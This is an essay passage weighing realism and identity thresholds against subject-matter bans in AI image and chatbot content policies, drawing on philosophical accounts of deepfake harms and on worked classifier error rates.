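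The best argument for the thresholds is probably that they leave room for fiction and art. A ban on graphic violence hinders a novelist who wants a battle scene for a book cover, but a rule that applies only to realistic pictures of real people affects neither the novelist nor political cartoonists.

A policy based on realism and identifiability protects satire less well when the satire looks or sounds real, as the Kamala Harris parody did. Barber (2023), in *Freedom of expression meets deepfakes*, rejects two simple answers to this problem. One is that deepfakes deserve no protection because they are fake by definition. The other is that automated systems may target them if, and only if, someone misleadingly presents them as authentic.

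### Cartoons that degrade real people

Suppose a councillor's opponents generate a sexual cartoon of her and post it in the town's Facebook group. It is clearly not a photograph, but everybody recognises her, and she has to chair a meeting the next day. A policy that bans sexual images only if they are realistic and show an identifiable person would allow the cartoon.

Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, explain how a fake can hurt someone even if nobody believes it. They retell a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to spread an obscene rumour about a political opponent. His campaign manager objects that nobody will believe it. Johnson knows that, but he wants to make the man deny it. Rini and Cohen use the term illocutionary harm for forcing people to speak about something they had every right not to discuss. Bariach and colleagues extend the idea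 to private people, who may have to plead with platforms to remove a picture instead of holding a press conference.

A defender of the thresholds can reply that political cartoonists have always put politicians in this position. If forcing a politician to respond were enough to justify a ban, little satire would survive. This reply is good for the cartoon of a mayor taking a bribe but much weaker for the sexual cartoon of the councillor, because satirists can nearly always make their point without sexual images. The developer can keep the realism threshold for accusations and drop it for sexual content, but its policy would then depend partly on subject matter.

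### Can a developer enforce the thresholds?

A company's realism check is still useful even though a user can turn its cartoon into something lifelike with another company's software. A cartoon keeps only part of a person's face, so the second tool has to supply most of what makes the result convincing, and the second company is the right one to block it. Someone whose own software has no safeguards could have started there anyway, so the cartoon contributed little. A company that offers both steps can't rely on this argument and has to check every edit as carefully as a new request.

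Another objection is that software can't recognise most private people. Bariach and colleagues partly answer this with their idea of "indexical sufficiency", meaning that a model has learned enough about a particular person to depict them on request. If it hasn't, the likeness has to come from somewhere else, such as an uploaded photograph or an add-on trained on pictures of that person.

A company that runs its model on its own servers and doesn't allow add-ons can refuse sexual edits of uploaded photographs without knowing who is in them, but developers that release their models for anyone to download can't do this.

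The boundaries are also vague, which makes refusals unpredictable. Suppose an illustrator asks for five oil paintings of a real senator taking a bribe, and the realism classifier mistakes 30% of such paintings for photographs. If the errors are independent, there is an 83% chance that it will block at least one of the five. The illustrator will probably conclude, with some justification, that the system is arbitrary.

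Subject matter rules have vague edges too, since people disagree about what counts as gore. Unlike a subject ban, a threshold policy also lets the system respond by changing the picture. The system could offer the illustrator a flatter, more obviously painted version and explain why.

OpenAI already does something similar in the thinking mode of Images 2.0. It trained the model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, and it credits this for the much smaller share of rule-breaking images that the thinking mode produced in adversarial tests. OpenAI doesn't say how often the safe version was useful to the user.

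### Why are sexual deepfakes wrong?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a sexual deepfake wrong, and their answers affect whether a policy should require realism. Much of the debate concerns a case from Carl Öhman, which *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) discusses at length. In this case, a man uses a woman's public photographs to make a sexual deepfake of her. The technology guarantees that she will never find out and that nobody else can see it.

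Many people feel that a man who makes a sexual deepfake of a woman has wronged her, even if nobody else can ever know about it. But they don't usually condemn private sexual fantasies, and it is hard to say how such a deepfake differs from a fantasy. Öhman calls this the pervert's dilemma. Kirkpatrick thinks the man has done wrong but concedes that some people don't share the intuition.

Öhman's solution is to look at the practice instead of the single case. Making sexual deepfakes is overwhelmingly something men do to women, and it helps degrade women as a group, whereas fantasizing is not gendered in the same way. Realism isn't essential to this account. Öhman considers a man who privately makes very realistic sexual drawings of women he has seen, and thinks that whether this is wrong depends on the role such drawing plays in society. If sexual cartoons of female colleagues became a common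 way to humiliate them, the same argument would apply.

Kirkpatrick objects that a rich and powerful man would also be a victim if someone made a sexual deepfake of him, so gender oppression can't be the whole explanation. It may still explain why the practice is worse for women.

Realism is part of the right to digital self-representation that de Ruiter (2021) defends in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*. Under this right, others may not manipulate a person's image or voice in "hyper-realistic footage" to which that person would object. She reasons that our faces and voices are central to who we are, both to ourselves and to other people, which makes it hard for victims to dissociate themselves from a convincing fake. The right doesn't depend on deception, which she treats as a separate factor along with the maker's intent, so even a labelled fake can violate it.

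Kate, a victim de Ruiter quotes, said that a photoshopped picture is static and can be obviously fake, but that seeing her own face move in a video made her panic about having no control. This is some evidence that realism matters to victims, but it comes from one person, and the video differed from a photoshopped picture in movement as well as realism. De Ruiter's reasoning could also support a broader right than the one she proposes, because a good caricature uses a person's face too.

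Rini and Cohen's answer has several parts, and realism matters differently in each:

- **Virtual domination** is their name for turning a particular woman into a digital toy that does whatever the user wants. It requires a real target, but a cartoon could probably serve the same purpose.
- **Illocutionary harm** doesn't require realism, but a more lifelike fake puts the victim under more pressure to respond.
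- **Panoptic gaslighting** means using many fakes to make people doubt their own memories. It does require realism, because the victim has to wonder whether the events really happened.

The last of these is speculative but has some basis in experiments. In one experiment that Rini and Cohen cite, people who saw doctored video of themselves cheating in a gambling game were willing to sign false confessions.

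The philosophers Story and Jenkins argue that people have a right not to have others tamper with their social identity, and that distributing a sexual deepfake without consent violates it. Realism makes the violation more serious because a lifelike video is harder to doubt than a drawing or a story, but the right covers less realistic fakes too. Kirkpatrick points out that this account explains what is wrong with distributing a deepfake but not what is wrong with making one and keeping it private. Story and Jenkins accept this and are unsure whether doing so is inherently wrong. If it is not, an AI developer's main reason for refusing to make a deepfake is the risk that the user will share it.

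Kirkpatrick thinks the wrong of a deepfake lies in making it, because that usurps the person's authority over what their face and voice appear to do. Similarly, if you owe someone £50 and he steals your chequebook and forges a cheque for that amount, he wrongs you even though he gets only what you owed him, because authorising the payment was up to you. Kirkpatrick allows for artistic depiction, on the grounds that a drawing interprets its subject while a deepfake uses the person's biometric features as raw material. This distinction depends on how someone made the picture, not on how real it looks. It is awkward for AI developers because a cartoon that a model generates from someone's photograph seems both to interpret the person and to use their biometric features as raw material.

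*Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (Benn, 2025) poses the greatest challenge to both thresholds. Benn argues that making pornography requires a person's consent if it uses either their likeness or a photograph of them. Filtering the photograph, even to make it look like a cartoon, doesn't remove the need for consent. Making the person unrecognisable doesn't either, because the picture still derives from them.

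An image's connection to a real person can be too weak to matter, as when someone takes only a single pixel of skin colour from a photograph. Without any connection, resemblance may not be enough to make an image a picture of someone. Benn borrows the example of an ant that crawls across sand and happens to trace a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, for much the same reason that an invented face isn't a picture of a stranger who looks like it.

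Benn's account would help the woman who recognises her own photograph in an edited image whose face nobody else would recognise. It also suggests a rule that is fairly easy to enforce and applies to the input rather than the output. A developer can refuse every sexual edit of an uploaded photograph unless it can establish consent, whatever the style of the result and whoever could recognise the person.

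Of these accounts, only De Ruiter's makes realism essential to the wrong in general, whereas nearly all require a connection to a real person. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio‑technical continuation of gendered power*, likewise reports that a growing body of scholarship puts the central harm in making and circulating the images without consent, not in deceiving viewers. So for sexual content, a developer has good reason to keep the identity threshold and drop the realism one. Legislators have to be more careful than companies about banning drawings, because legislators can send people to prison, while a company only has to decline to make the drawing.

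### Content that neither threshold fits

Developers ban sexual content involving minors in any style, and a realism or identity threshold would make that ban worse. Such an image can be illegal even if it is a drawing of an invented child, as the anime conviction in the United States shows. With a threshold, the developer would also have to rely on software to determine whether an image looks real or shows an actual child, and a mistake could do terrible harm. The usual argument for allowing fiction is weak here, because a serious book about abuse doesn't need sexual images of a child. OpenAI says it runs several separate evaluations for its higher-risk categories involving minors.

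OpenAI prompted Images 2.0 for technical images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and found a few accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI then set its safeguards as if the model had high capability in biology. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy specifically for images and applies it to all of the model's inputs and outputs.

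An infographic doesn't look like a photograph and needn't show anyone. Drawing it as a cartoon wouldn't make it safer, though an error in a crucial step might. The developer therefore has to judge whether the information is correct and useful, which requires expertise in biology. OpenAI says its monitor performed about as well on 772 such images as the company's similar monitors do on text, but gives no figures.

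Hateful propaganda is another difficult case for the thresholds. A cartoon that portrays an ethnic group as vermin is unrealistic and depicts no identifiable person, but it targets the whole group. Such cartoons often rely on exaggeration, so a realism threshold would exempt some of the worst examples.

### Text about real people

Text can be realistic in the sense that it can pass as a record of something real. A made-up email in which a mayor demands a bribe is realistic, while a short story in which she demands one isn't. The realism threshold therefore carries over from images to text if it tests how the text is presented. Quotation marks, a date and an official letterhead make a fabrication look more like a record. The quality of the writing is a poor guide to realism, since any modern chatbot can write a convincing email.

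Small changes to someone's words can do serious harm. Rini and Cohen describe how, in 2016, someone posted a video of a speech by Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, then governor of Jakarta, with one word missing. The omission made him seem to criticise the Koran instead of the opponents who were exploiting it. He lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy. The picture was genuine, so a check for fake-looking images would not have detected the change.

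Fabricated words can also wrong a person when they match what that person thinks or feels. Rini and Cohen use the short story "Cat Person", in which a student's friend takes her phone and sends a blunt rejection to a man she has been avoiding. The message expresses what the student feels, but she would never have put it that way. A chatbot that writes a "leaked" message from a real person could wrong them in the same way, even if it guessed their opinions correctly.

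Identifiability works differently in text because the user normally has to write down whom they mean. A developer that would never recognise a private woman's face can at least see her name. But it may not know whether "Sarah Jones from accounts" exists, and thousands of real people are called Sarah Jones. A description can also identify someone without naming them. The developer can reasonably assume that a private person is real if the request gives details that only an acquaintance would know.

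The philosophical accounts give less guidance on sexual stories about real people. The right De Ruiter describes covers a person's image and voice, and Benn's argument depends on a likeness or a photograph. But a sexual story about a named classmate could humiliate her much as a cartoon could, and a chatbot that refuses to write one does very little harm to literature. The case for refusing is weaker if the story satirizes a president.

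Chatbots that imitate real people raise a further problem, because the user can talk to them. *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* (Young, 2026) takes its examples from the Holodeck in *Star Trek*, a room that generates lifelike people and places. In one episode, an engineer named Geordi La Forge asks the computer to recreate Leah Brahms, an expert, to help him with a technical problem. He becomes attached to the simulation. When the real Brahms later comes aboard, she is nothing like the simulation, and she is angry when she discovers the program.

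La Forge knew all along that he was talking to a simulation, so a rule against deception would not cover the case. Young thinks the wrong is making an interactive version of someone available without their permission. He proposes a "right not to be simulated", which would be a strong presumption rather than an absolute ban. A simulation doesn't have to be accurate to violate this right, because even a poor one exploits the person's identity.

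The technology is no longer purely fictional. Young cites a project in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people and built an AI agent to represent each of them.

A right this broad would block useful conversations if developers applied it to everyone. Schoolchildren can learn from questioning a simulated Napoleon, and voters might learn from questioning a simulated senator if the chatbot sticks to the senator's public record. The case for refusing is strongest when the person being simulated is private and the conversation is sexual, or when the user wants a substitute for someone who has broken off contact. So identity matters more than realism for chatbots too, and how much it matters depends on the user's purpose.

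### Three designs and eight cases

A developer could build its policy in three ways:

- **Subject matter only.** Block sexual content, graphic violence, hateful content and dangerous instructions, whoever they show and in whatever style.
- **Thresholds only.** Block a picture if it looks real and shows an identifiable person who hasn't agreed to it. Allow everything else.
- **Combination.** Always block sexual content involving minors, hateful propaganda and dangerous instructions. Block sexual content of adults if it shows a real person who hasn't agreed, in any style. Block violence and damaging accusations only if the picture looks real and also shows a real person who hasn't agreed. Label other realistic scenes that could mislead people.

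| Case | Subject matter only | Thresholds only | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Photo-like picture of the actual mayor taking a bribe** | Allow | Block | Block |
| **Photo-like picture of an invented mayor taking a bribe** | Allow | Allow | Allow with a label |
| **Gory anti-war cartoon of a real president** | Block | Allow | Allow |
| **Photo-like sexual image of a real adult, without consent** | Block | Block | Block |
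| **Sexual cartoon of a recognisable adult, without consent** | Block | Allow | Block |
| **Photo-like nude of an invented adult** | Block | Allow | Allow, if clearly an adult |
| **Sexual content involving an invented minor, in any style** | Block | Allow | Block |
| **Accurate infographic on making a toxin** | Block | Allow | Block |

The subject matter policy blocks the anti-war cartoon but allows the fake of the mayor taking a bribe. The developer could add bribery to its list, but someone would soon fake the mayor doing something else. The threshold policy handles both of these cases well but gets the sexual cartoon and the last two rows seriously wrong.

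The combination does best on this test, but it was almost certain to, because anyone who writes such a policy can add a rule for each awkward case. It is also harder to explain to users, needs more classifiers than either of the other policies, and would block a sexual caricature of a senator that a US court might well protect as satire.

### When the classifiers make mistakes

The next table shows how much harmful content each design would catch with imperfect software. It assumes that every check catches 90% of what it should, apart from the exceptions below, and that errors are independent. It doesn't count harmful content caught only because a check flagged it by mistake.

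| Harmful picture | Subject matter only | Thresholds only | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Photo-like fake of a well-known mayor taking a bribe** | 0% | 81% | 73% |
| **Photo-like sexual fake of a film star** | 90% | 81% | 81% |
| **Sexual cartoon of the film star** | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| **Photo-like sexual fake of a private person, if the developer relies on face matching** | 90% | 9% | 9% |
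| **The same fake, if the developer assumes that everyone in an uploaded photograph is real** | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| **Infographic on making a toxin** | 90% | 0% | 90% |

The combination does slightly worse than the thresholds on the fake bribe because it requires three correct judgments: that the scene is damaging, looks real and shows a real person. The developer could drop the first check and catch 81%, but would then also block a harmless fake of the mayor riding a horse.

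The row on face matching assumes that the system recognises one private person in ten, which may be generous. The row below it assumes that the software detects 99% of the photorealistic people in uploads, as OpenAI's classifier did in its 2025 test. Switching from matching faces to detecting any photorealistic person protects private victims far more than any likely improvement in face recognition. It also means people must prove who they are before making sexual edits of their own photographs, which seems tolerable.

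False alarms mainly affect satire. Suppose the realism check wrongly flags 5% of cartoons as realistic, and the identity check wrongly matches 5% of invented faces to real people. A cartoon of an invented mayor is blocked only if both checks are wrong, which happens once in 400 cases. But a cartoon of the actual mayor already meets the identity threshold, so an error in the realism check is enough to block it, and the policy will block up to one in 20 such cartoons. A developer that cares about political cartoons should therefore test its realism classifier on cartoons of real politicians, not just on cartoons in general.

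The most worrying errors concern age. A policy that bans all sexual images doesn't need to know how old anyone is. If its check for sexual content catches 90%, it misses 100 of every 1,000 images that sexualise a minor. The combination allows sexual images of invented adults, so it catches these images only if it also gets the age right. With a 90% age check, it misses 190. If the developer raises the age check to 99% by treating everyone who might be under 18 as a minor, the policy misses 109, but it also refuses many images of young-looking invented adults. Some companies will decide that allowing lawful erotica doesn't justify even nine extra misses, which is a respectable reason to ban sexual images altogether.
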